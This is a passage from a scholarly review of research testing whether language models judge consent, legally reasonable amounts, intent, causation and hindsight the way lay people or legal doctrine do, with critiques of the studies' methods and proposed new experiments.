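Researchers could test these explanations by having a model rate consent in a story with no lie. If the model rated the honest sale 7, then 2.42 would be a real denial of consent, but if it rated the honest sale 4, it might tend to give low ratings in general. Researchers could also compare a model with its base version, before the later training, as Arbel recommends for future work. If the base version rated consent as high as people do, the later training would be the likely cause.

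The difference in level comes from a single story, and the other results on consent only partly match it. In the 2025 study of the hidden fee, fewer models resembled lay people on consent than on either of the other two questions. Across all three questions, however, slightly more than half of the models in the revision were closer to lay people than to the legally trained group. Models may judge an outright lie by a salesperson more strictly than a fee that the contract discloses.

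### Have the models learned a lay concept?

Arbel concludes that models learned the patterns behind ordinary judgments of reasonableness from the way people write. A simpler explanation may be that they were trained on the studies themselves. The articles by Sommers and by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers came out in 2020, and Jaeger's came out in 2021. All three appeared before the models' training ended, along with abstracts, reviews and blog posts describing the results.

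Arbel argues that models cannot memorize all their training data. Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 214 tokens for each parameter (Arbel writes 214,000, which seems to be a slip). Such a model has to learn general patterns, but it can still remember the main finding of a widely discussed article without storing the full text.

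Another reply is that, according to Arbel's summary, the revision used scenarios with the same structure as the originals but different text. This makes it harder for a model to repeat a stored answer. But a model that has learned the general finding, that people see less consent when a lie concerns what the thing is, could still apply it to a bicycle, a tattoo or anything else.

Arbel sees the same problem with *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), in which a business student tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had shown for seven million Pepsi points. The judge held that no reasonable person would have understood the advertisement as an offer. Arbel thinks testing current models on this case would be fruitless, because they have all trained on the materials that first-year law students read. Far fewer people have written about Jaeger's trucks than about the jet, so the problem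 is smaller for the trucks, but it still exists.

The problem is likely to get worse. Arbel's website offers a "study pack" on his article that sets out the human findings and the model results, and describes itself as useful for training models. A future model trained on it could reproduce the pattern for essential and material lies without having learned it from ordinary speech. The best protection is to test models on human experiments that were unpublished when the models were trained.

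Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Arbel treats the consistency across eight models as a sign that the findings do not depend on how any one of them was built. If the eight were independent and each had an even chance of going either way, at least seven would follow the human pattern only about 3.5% of the time. But different companies train their models on much of the same web text and refine them by similar methods. If the same article was in the training data of all eight, their agreement is closer to one result than to eight.

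Matching the direction of people's responses is also an easy test when a story has only two versions. Unless the changed detail has no effect, a model's score can only rise or fall, so even a model that guessed would often be right. A harder test would vary a detail in several steps, as Jaeger's experiments did with five levels of common practice. A model would then have to reproduce the gradual rise in people's scores as well as its direction.

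Arbel concedes that he cannot completely rule out leakage from the published studies, the models inferring what he wanted, or chance. He adds that the human studies may be flawed or fail to generalize, in which case a model that matched them would reproduce a mistake.

### When is direction enough?

Arbel's main reply is that people often need to know only the direction of an effect. He thinks models are better at answering "what tends to matter" than "how much should we adjust". In one of his examples, a regulator wants to know whether the label "made from natural fruit" misleads people about a juice with artificial flavours. Some model sessions are given only the front of the packet, and others are also given the list of ingredients. If the sessions given only the front are much more likely to answer that the juice is entirely natural, the regulator has a reason to pay for a proper survey.

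That use is sensible, because a false alarm would waste only the money spent on the survey. But many legal questions concern an absolute level rather than the effect of a change. A judge in a case like *Leonard* has to decide whether a reasonable person could have taken the advertisement seriously, not whether a disclaimer would have made it seem less serious. Arbel imagines her noting a model's estimate that 68% of teenagers would see an offer, then giving it little weight because of how contract law defines an offer. His own experiments found this kind of estimate unreliable. In the story about the loyalty points, a judge who relied on the models' average would have concluded that ordinary people see no consent, although most of the evidence indicates that they lean towards seeing it.

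Models also reflect the attitudes of the time they were trained, while people's views of consent or safety may change. Arbel recommends that courts disclose the model and the prompt, let both sides challenge them, and check the results against surveys when the stakes are high. These steps would expose a poorly chosen prompt, but they could not correct an error that most models share.

Training a model on human answers can bring its answers closer to people's. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) concluded that current models fall short of simulating how jurors reason. They then trained an open model further on the responses of human mock jurors, and its accuracy and agreement with people improved significantly. They did not repeat Arbel's experiments, so their results don't show whether newer models would find as much consent as people do in the story about the loyalty points. The extra training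 also requires surveying people first, which reduces the savings that make models attractive.

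## Do language models and people name the same reasonable amounts?

Arbel mainly tested models for directional agreement with people, but asking for a number tests level agreement more directly. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared the amounts that people and language models named for 25 things the law might judge by reasonableness.

The researchers took 13 questions from Tobia's survey of reasonable amounts and wrote 12 more. The questions cover topics such as the wait for a criminal trial, the interest rate on a loan and the number of hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked about half for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones.

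The 26 models were 2024 and 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and each answered every question 20 times. The researchers gave them the same instructions as the people who gave reasonable amounts, which were to name the "legally reasonable quantity" and to imagine judging it in a legal setting. They also told the models to give only a number, without any reasoning, so the study measures the models' immediate answers. The models might name different amounts if they could reason first.

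### Three tests

As with consent ratings, models could match people's average answer without matching how much people disagree. Patel and colleagues therefore ran three tests on each question.

The first, the Brown–Forsythe test, compares spread. It takes each answer's distance from the median (the middle answer) of its own group and checks whether the average distance differs between people and models. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the whole distribution. For every possible amount, it compares the share of people who named that amount or less with the share of model answers at or below it, and takes the largest gap. For attorneys' hourly fees, the largest gap was 75 percentage points.

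The third, the Brunner–Munzel test, checks whether models or people tend to name larger amounts. It estimates the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means that neither group tends to name larger amounts. The result was 94% for the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation.

After a correction for 25 tests of each kind, people and models differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in the whole distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. They differed in all three on 16. Only two questions showed no significant difference on any test. One was about how long a building project can overrun, and the other was about how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them.

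### Do the models track people?

Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models do "a fairly good job" of tracking human judgments. The statistically significant differences don't refute this, because with more than 200 people and usually about 500 model answers per question, the tests can detect differences too small to matter in practice. This is especially likely because Patel and colleagues count 20 answers from one model as 20 separate participants.

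Patel and colleagues base their favourable verdict largely on how the plotted answers look. They write that on no question is the models' mean or median "wildly divergent" from people's, but they don't say how large a gap would count as wildly divergent. One possible yardstick is how much people differ from each other. The fourth column of the table measures this as the distance from the human median within which at least half of people's answers fell.

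| Quantity | People's median | Models' median | Half of people were within | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration detention | 10 days | 90 days | 8 days | 94% |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 79% |
| Profits a carmaker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% | 5 points | 17% |
| Length of a non-compete agreement | 6 months | 12 months | Not reported | 78% |
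| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 25 points | 29% |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |

By this measure, the models' median for traffic stops and repeat pollution is no further from the human median than many people's answers are. It is further away for trials and car safety. For immigration detention the difference is 80 days, while half of people's answers fell within a tenth of that distance from the human median. A ninefold difference seems wildly divergent.

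But Patel and colleagues chose these medians to illustrate a possible bias, so the medians probably exaggerate the typical gap. On six of the 25 questions, neither group tended to name significantly larger amounts. These questions covered the time to accept a business contract, the number of loud events at a football field and the share of medical details a patient wants to hear, among others. The verdict is fair for questions like these but too generous for immigration detention and attorneys' fees.

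The human answers also vary between surveys. Tobia's participants gave a mean of 10 weeks for a legally reasonable wait before trial, which is closer to the models' 12 weeks than to the 6 weeks in the newer survey. A few very long answers can raise a mean without affecting a median, so the two human figures may be less inconsistent than they seem. A gap of a few weeks between people and models may therefore depend on which survey and which average a researcher uses.

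### One answer where people give many

When Patel and colleagues asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, almost every model answer was 24 hours. The models' answers also clustered around $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park and 5% for spending on car safety.

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Anyone with a speedometer can apply the rule, but applying the standard requires judgment about the road, the weather and the traffic. Patel and colleagues argue that on questions such as landlord notice, the models treat a standard as if it were a rule.

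The models' answers were often, but not always, closer together than people's. For 22 of the questions, the researchers report the distance from the median within which half of each group's answers fell. This distance was smaller for models on 13 questions, the same on four and larger on five. On immigration detention, it was 60 days for models and 8 for people. People sometimes gave uniform answers too. Patel and colleagues cite the number of data breaches a technology company can have in a year, to which most models answered zero, but at least half of the people also gave the same answer as each other.

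The comparison also combines each model's agreement with itself and agreement between models. A person who answered the same question 20 times would probably repeat herself, so a model that does so is not unusually uniform. It is more striking that models from six companies agreed on 24 hours. Comparing one typical answer from each of the 26 models with people's answers would measure agreement between models more cleanly.

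*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found similar agreement among models that marked answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left a point open, three trained examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the majority reading.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also finds that people disagree much more than models do, but interprets the models' agreement more favourably, as consistent with other evidence that models simulate human answers accurately. As with Arbel's eight models, however, agreement between models is weak evidence that they match people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. If people are divided, a single confident number hides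 their disagreement, which may be what the judge most needs to know about.

### Whose answers do the models resemble?

Patel and colleagues also compared the models with different groups of people. They made a profile of each group's typical answers to the 25 questions, rescaled so that questions about dollars did not outweigh questions about days. They calculated the cosine similarity between the models' profiles and each group's. The similarity is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions, and it falls as their proportions differ more.

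| Groups compared | Average similarity to the models | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.702 and 0.695 | 0.10 |
| People aged 45 or over and people aged 18–44 | 0.706 and 0.691 | 0.20 |
| White and non-white people | 0.702 and 0.686 | 0.22 |
| People with and without a bachelor's degree | 0.706 and 0.687 | 0.25 |

The models' answers were closer to those of men, older people, white people and graduates, but the differences were small. All four are statistically significant, but this means less than usual because the researchers generated thousands of artificial respondents, drawing each answer separately from a group's real answers to that question. With enough artificial respondents, even a trivial difference becomes significant, and the test cannot show whether a new sample of people would produce the same result. Only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable amounts were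 in the non-white group.

Groups of people rarely differed on individual questions, but men named higher interest rates and permit prices than women did, and graduates named higher attorneys' fees than non-graduates. The models' answers on fees were closer to the graduates'. Graduates may have a better idea of what lawyers charge, and the models were trained on a lot of text about it, so the similarity need not reflect shared values.

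### A lean towards government and companies?

Patel and colleagues see a more worrying pattern in the medians. The models' answers allowed the government longer traffic stops, waits before trial and immigration detention than people's answers did. They also allowed longer warrantless GPS tracking of a suspect's car, with a median of 2 compared with 1 for people (the article gives these figures in days, although the question asked for weeks). The models' answers seemed to favour companies too, with a smaller share of profits for car safety and longer non-compete agreements, which stop former employees from working for competitors.

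Other answers in the same study showed the opposite tendency. The models tended to name lower prices for a demonstration permit, which favours protesters over the city. They also tended to allow smaller unexpected costs on a building contract and fewer data breaches at a technology company, so they were stricter with business on those questions.

Some questions are hard to classify. Someone who gives 30% as the "reasonable" chance that a company will pollute again may trust the company or may be demanding that it do better. A longer wait before trial helps the prosecution in some cases and gives the defence time to prepare in others. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not write the questions to detect bias and that the pattern needs further study.

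### Could the models be recalling legal figures?

Some of the differences might arise because the researchers asked for a *legally* reasonable amount, and on some questions the law sets a number. A model trained on statutes and legal guides may recall that number, while most people don't know it and have to use their own judgment.

Landlord notice fits this hypothesis best. California and Ohio both presume that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, and the models almost always answered 24 hours. This answer, at least, seems to have been available in the models' training data. Patel and colleagues doubt that the answers to their questions were available there, as the minimum age for a senator would be. State laws differ, however, and Arizona generally requires two days' notice.

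The models' median for immigration detention also matches a legal figure, the 90 days the government normally has under federal law to deport someone after a removal order becomes final. The government generally has to detain the person during that time. The question was how long the government "can" detain an immigrant, which sounds like a request for the legal limit.

However, if every model had recalled the 90-day period, their answers would have clustered around it, but at least half were 60 or more days away. Some models may have recalled other figures, such as the six months of detention after a removal order that the Supreme Court treated as presumptively reasonable in *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001). But the more legal figures the hypothesis includes, the more easily it can fit almost any answer.

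The match is weaker for criminal trials. The Speedy Trial Act normally requires a federal trial to begin within 70 days (10 weeks) of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance in court, whichever is later. The models' median was 12 weeks. Their answers were also as widely spread as people's, which would be surprising if they had all recalled the same limit.

Models' recall of legal limits cannot explain several other differences. No general law sets the share of profits that a carmaker should spend on extra safety, or a reasonable chance that a company will pollute again. Traffic stops have no fixed time limit either, because the Supreme Court ties their length to the purpose of the stop. GPS tracking fits the hypothesis especially poorly. The Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car and following its movements is a search, which normally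 requires a warrant, so a model that simply recited the law would probably have answered zero.

So recall of the law could plausibly explain the answers on landlord notice and possibly those on immigration detention, but it explains most of the rest poorly. Nobody has tested this directly. Legal limits on detention are often longer than ordinary people would choose, so a model that repeats them will seem to favour the government even if its training gave it no such tendency. Whether the answer comes from recall or from such a tendency, someone who relied on it would be misled about public opinion.

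An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only the law in the question. Researchers could ask some model sessions about detention in the United States, others about an imaginary country with no time limit, and others about a country with a legal limit of 20 days. If the models are recalling a figure, their answers should fall towards people's 10 days for the imaginary country and move towards 20 days for the country with that limit. If they favour the government for some other reason, their answers for the imaginary country should still be much higher than people's.

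People should answer the same versions of the questions. If people who learn about the 90-day period also name much longer times, the original gap probably arose because the models had legal information that people lacked. The researchers could also ask the models about landlords in California and Arizona, to see whether their answer changes from 24 hours to 48. A simpler first step would be to ask how long the government *should* detain someone instead of how long it *can*.

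### Does rewording change the answer?

Patel and colleagues used only one wording of each question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how much wording matters, using 138 short insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already given their views on. In one dispute, a home policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that it did.

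The researchers put each of 138 disputes to 15 models in nine ways. For example, they reversed the order of "yes or no", asked whether the person was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. At least one wording changed the verdict in all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model.

That result makes the models look worse than they are. One of the nine wordings asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which would confuse many people too, and the researchers had no human answers to the different wordings for comparison. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdict stayed the same in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was much steadier than most, giving the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

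A model's answers can be steadier without being closer to people's. GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of the disputes when Purushothama and colleagues used the simplest wording and chose the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into verdicts. Always answering that the person was covered would have matched the majority on 61%.

Most of the other models were small, and many had little training beyond predicting text, so they are a poor guide to current systems. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's answers changed relatively little with rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still did not match human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the most advanced commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, although they still sometimes give implausible answers.

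The difficulty of the question also matters. Jonathan Choi (2025) used a model to rewrite each of five contract disputes 2,000 times and concluded that language models are unreliable judges. *Generative Gap Filling* reanalyses his figures for GPT-4.1. Rewording reversed the model's verdict at most 3% of the time in two disputes, between 2% and 9% of the time in a third, and roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the other two. All five came from hard appellate litigation, so they probably exaggerate how often rewording would change the verdict in an easier case, although a judge is most likely to consult a model when a case is hard.

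Some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than the wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked models 500 difficult legal questions 20 times each in identical wording. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A study of rewording therefore also needs to repeat the original question to show how often the answer changes by chance. Purushothama and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reading the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of collecting one randomly generated answer.

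Irrelevant remarks can also influence a model's answers. Harvard Law School describes a study in which Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of legal interpretation, in more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

A lawyer could exploit this sensitivity by trying many wordings and showing the court only the one that produced a helpful answer, a tactic that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". A court could guard against this by requiring both sides to agree on several wordings before anyone sees the answers and to disclose every result.

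## Do language models judge intent and causation as people do?

Cognitive scientists had already published hundreds of vignettes about causation and moral judgment when language models became able to answer questions about short stories, so researchers could give the same vignettes to models. The two studies that established this approach date from 2023. Companies have long since replaced the models tested in them, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

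### Separating the factors in a story

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral dilemmas, taken from 24 papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who has no permission to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether Billy caused the horse to break.

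Two experts also labelled the factors in each story. In this one, Billy's act is abnormal because it breaks a rule, and the horse breaks only because both children are on it. To estimate the effect of abnormality, Nie and colleagues subtracted the share of "yes" answers in all stories with a normal event from the share in all stories with an abnormal one. For people, the difference was about 25 percentage points. For models, they could often use the probability that the model assigned to "yes".

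One version of GPT-3.5 responded to abnormality more strongly than people did, while the smallest models hardly responded at all. People were more likely to name an event as the cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4 and the first version of Claude did the same, but ChatGPT did the opposite.

Overall agreement between models and people was low. Nie and colleagues classified the human answers to each story as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 matched this classification for 43% of the causal stories, compared with 35% for answering "no" every time.

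A model can also match a factor's average effect on people's answers while missing how that effect differs between stories. Suppose that breaking a rule raises people's "yes" answers by 60 points when both acts are needed for the outcome, but lowers them by 10 points when either act is enough. With equal numbers of both kinds of story, the average effect is a rise of 25 points. A model whose "yes" answers rose by 25 points in every story would match that average but miss the reversal in stories where either act is enough.

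### Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, avoided this problem by repeating eight whole experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, including Knobe's experiment about the indifferent chairman. They usually collected 100 answers from each model.

When asked about a company chairman whose business decision harmed or helped the environment as a side effect, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered that he had harmed it intentionally and never that he had helped it intentionally. Among people, 82% said the harm was intentional and 23% said the help was. These three models therefore exaggerated the human pattern, while Llama 2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

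None of the models followed a consistent legal definition of "intentionally", which would have led them to treat the two stories alike. The chairman acted intentionally in both stories if the word covers everything a person knows will happen, and in neither if it covers only what the person wants to happen.

The uniform answers are a problem for anyone who wants to use models in place of a survey. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which had models repeat 14 earlier studies, found that a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, left almost no variation and exaggerated the effects. Almeida and colleagues had already raised the temperature to get more variety, but the models still gave uniform answers about the chairman. His story is also one of the best known in experimental philosophy, so the models may have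 learned the published result.

### When does the effect appear in training?

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) had models rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional the side effect was in each of 80 less famous stories. The side effect was harmful in half the stories and beneficial in the other half. In one story, Bill knows that a gadget will kill babies but doesn't care, and releases it to meet a deadline.

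The researchers tested several small open models before and after fine-tuning, the second stage of a model's training. The gap in the table is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

| Who answered | Gap before fine-tuning | Harmful side effect, after fine-tuning | Beneficial side effect, after fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
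| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures come from only 22 people, who read 20 of the stories, so Raimondi and colleagues treat them as a rough reference point. The effect had the same direction in every fine-tuned model, but its size varied widely. Llama and Mistral rated even the beneficial side effects as more intentional than not. The level of these ratings is closer to a definition of intent based on what a person foresees than to people's answers.

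Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out the effect. This counts against the idea that models simply repeat published findings, since models are trained on most of their text before fine-tuning. But base models have had little training in answering questions on a scale, and a model that chose numbers almost at random would also show no gap. Researchers could check whether the base models rated a deliberate killing as more intentional than an accident. If they did not, the small gaps would show only that the models could not do the task.

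The researchers also tried to remove the effect by running each story through both versions of a model and, partway through, replacing the fine-tuned version's internal state with the base version's. At the best layer, the gap fell almost to zero in all three models they tried. They describe this as a precise way to remove a bias with little harm to the model's other abilities. But Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%. The base version scored 43%, so the change seems to have undone much of what Mistral learned in fine-tuning.

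### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 rated intention higher when the harm was a means to the person's goal than when it was a side effect. This resembles the Model Penal Code's distinction between purpose and knowledge, since someone who uses a harm as a means is trying to bring it about.

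GPT-4 also gave higher ratings when the harm was avoidable than when it would have happened anyway. The legal definition of purpose gives no basis for this difference. Someone who shoots a man to get his money kills him on purpose even if the man would have died that day anyway.

None of these studies asked a model to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, a distinction that matters more in many homicide trials. Shen and colleagues' stories about John would suit such a test. Law professors sorted them more accurately than lay people did, so a model's accuracy and particular mistakes could show which group it resembled. Researchers would need to write new stories in the same format, because the originals have been public since 2011 and models may have trained on them.

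### Does breaking a rule make someone a cause?

Almeida and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe in which Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector. When the detector needs two people to trigger it, people see Billy as more of a cause if he disobeyed his boss, but when either person is enough, disobeying makes him seem less of a cause.

When it took two people to set off the detector, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, as people do, although the result for Claude 2.1 was not statistically significant. The but-for test does not make this distinction, because the detector would not have gone off without Billy, whatever his boss had told him.

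The models disagreed when one person was enough. In the table, a positive effect means that breaking the rule made Billy seem more of a cause. The last column shows how closely each model's average ratings followed people's across all 16 versions of the experiment.

| Model | Effect of breaking the rule when one person is enough (Cohen's *d*) | 95% confidence interval | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
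| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 | 0.24 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 | Not significant |

GPT-4's answers had by far the highest overall correlation with people's, but they moved in the wrong direction on the comparison the experiment was designed to make. They are consistent with a simple tendency to name the wrongdoer as the cause.

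GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also departed from legal doctrine. Neither arrival is a but-for cause here, and courts that make an exception for such cases usually treat both as causes. Under either approach, Billy's disobedience does not affect factual causation.

Almeida and colleagues describe Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 as closer to people on this point. But the 100 answers were spread over 16 versions, about six each, and both intervals include zero, which is the effect doctrine predicts. In both models, the effect of breaking the rule depended significantly on whether the detector needed one person or two, which is better evidence for a lay pattern.

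### Working out what happened

Choosing which event to call the cause is different from working out which events occurred. Suppose either a fire or burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then finds burnt toast should think a fire less likely. Psychologists call this inference explaining away. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found explaining away in GPT-4o and Claude, but not in Gemini Pro or GPT-3.5.

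*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared models' probability judgments with people's on causal problems. The models that matched people least did so more closely when asked to reason step by step, with correlations of up to about 0.85.

These studies compare models with probability theory and with people, but not with the law. In *Burrage*, for example, good reasoning about probability would help a model estimate whether Banka would have died without the heroin, but it would not be enough to decide whether his death "results from" a drug that contributed to it but may not have been necessary.

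### Does knowing the outcome affect models more than people?

Hindsight bias makes people's judgments of negligence depart from the legal test, so a model without this bias would differ from lay people but follow the legal test more closely.

Almeida and colleagues tested models from 2023 on the version of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment in which participants estimate the risk before they learn the outcome. The outcome affected GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 more than it affected people. The largest effect on people was 0.83, while the effects on these three models were between 1.43 and 5.97 across all six judgments. Gemini Pro gave only 28 valid answers out of 100, too few to say much about it.

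Part of the exaggeration comes from the measure, Cohen's *d*, which is larger when individual answers vary less. The models' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.88, against 1.62 for people's, so the same difference in points would give a model a *d* about 1.8 times as large. That would raise a *d* of 0.83 to about 1.5, so the smaller spread probably can't account for most of Claude 2.1's results.

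| Judgment | People, one ending | Claude 2.1, one ending | Claude 2.1, both endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to expect no harm | 0.49 | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Claude 2.1's largest effect concerned the person's reasons to expect no harm, where it is hard to defend as sensible learning from the outcome.

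The models responded differently from one another when they saw both endings together. The outcome no longer significantly affected GPT-4's judgments of probability, reasons, recklessness or negligence, but GPT-4 still assigned much more blame and punishment when the ending was harmful. People responded similarly, though the outcome still had small effects on their other judgments. For Claude 2.1, the effects on reasons, recklessness and negligence shrank but remained large. For Llama 2, most effects grew.

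GPT-4's judgments of negligence therefore departed from legal doctrine when it saw one ending and came closer to it when it saw both. Its answers on punishment are not clearly a legal error, because criminal law often punishes a reckless person more severely if someone dies. In all 99 valid sessions, GPT-4 put the objective probability at 50% for both endings. This consistency is less impressive than it seems, because 50% looks more like a default than an estimate.

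The improvement might not help a court, because a court normally has only one outcome to describe. A judge could ask a model to consider how the same conduct might have turned out differently, since doing so reduced the bias in people. But Llama 2's results suggest that this could make some models worse.

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people, so that how morally good or bad an outcome is does not bias their judgments of intent. Almeida and colleagues' results on the chairman case and on hindsight suggest that the models of 2023 mostly did not meet even the human standard.

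### Have newer models improved?

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes more recent work on hindsight bias. Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' comparisons of patients' medical histories shifted with the outcome, a pattern consistent with hindsight bias. Neither result concerns legal judgments, although a negligence case against a doctor could depend on a similar comparison.

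Reasoning before answering does not necessarily bring a model's judgments closer to the law. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards anger unrelated to the case, then asked about blame and punishment in stories such as a drunk-driving injury or a careless data breach. When the models reasoned first, anger tended to increase both blame and punishment, as it does in people. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and disappeared or reversed in others. Jurors are not supposed to let unrelated anger affect a verdict, so the more human answers here are further from legal doctrine.

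*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with lawyers. It uses six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had already rated for guilt. Each case contained one passage pointing to guilt and another pointing to innocence. The human participants had rated guilt higher when the incriminating passage came last.

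The order of the evidence also affected GPT-4o and, in a similar but weaker way, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Bessis and colleagues found that instructions stressing legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification had only small and inconsistent effects. The weaker order effect made GPT-5.2 less like people on this point and closer to what the law expects, since the order of the passages does not change the evidence. But a rating of guilt combines judgments about the defendant's conduct, state of mind and causal role, so the study cannot show whether GPT-5.2 has a lay or a legal concept of any of them.

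### Testing a model against both standards

Comparing models only with people can be misleading, as another experiment by Almeida and colleagues shows. They repeated a study by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers in which people judged a capable adult's consent equally valid whether or not she had thought her decision through. All three models with usable results rated the consent as less valid when she had not. The models' ratings thus differed from people's but were closer to the canonical view, on which valid consent requires an autonomous decision.

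None of these studies compares a model with both lay people and legal doctrine on the same question about intent, causation or hindsight. A new experiment could do so with versions of a single story. Ms Hale owns a climbing wall. An inspector warns her that an anchor could give way, though it will probably hold. She opens the wall anyway because repairs would cost her a weekend's income. In most versions the anchor gives way and a climber falls.

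Each model session and each human participant would read one version. The table shows the detail that changes between versions and the answers each standard predicts. The lay predictions extend the human findings to a new story, so researchers would have to check them with new participants.

| Question | Detail that changes | Lay concept | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good were her reasons to expect the anchor to hold? | It holds, or it gives way | Worse if it gives way | The same |
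| Did she know that someone would be hurt? | The climber sprains an ankle, or dies | "Yes" more often after a death | No in both, because she was not practically certain |
| Did her decision to open the wall cause the fall? | Her business registration is valid, or expired last week | More of a cause if it had expired | A but-for cause in both |
| Did the injury result from the bad anchor? | An engineer testifies that a sound anchor would have prevented it, or that the bad one contributed but the climber's worn harness might have failed anyway | "Yes" in both | Yes in the first version, but not proven in the second under the but-for test |

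The fourth question is a safeguard against models that ignore every changed detail. Such a model would seem to follow the law's direction on the first three questions, but it would fail the fourth, where doctrine requires the answer to change.

A model might also ignore the severity of the injury, as the law requires, but apply the wrong legal definition of knowledge. For example, it might answer in both versions that Ms Hale knew someone would be hurt. Researchers could check for this by adding a version in which the inspector warns that the anchor is practically certain to give way and injure someone. Under the Model Penal Code, the answer should be no in the original versions and yes in the new one.

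Lawyers should answer the same questions, since their judgments may differ from the doctrine they are supposed to apply. Half of the sessions could ask for an everyday judgment and half for a legal one. A model that can separate the everyday concept from the legal one should answer the fourth question differently in the two kinds of session.

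## Which standard should a model's legal and moral concepts match?

Experiments can show whether a model answers more like lay people or a legal textbook, but not which it should resemble. Legal scholars have long argued about a similar question, whether the law should move towards the ordinary concept when it differs from the legal one.

### Should the law follow ordinary concepts?

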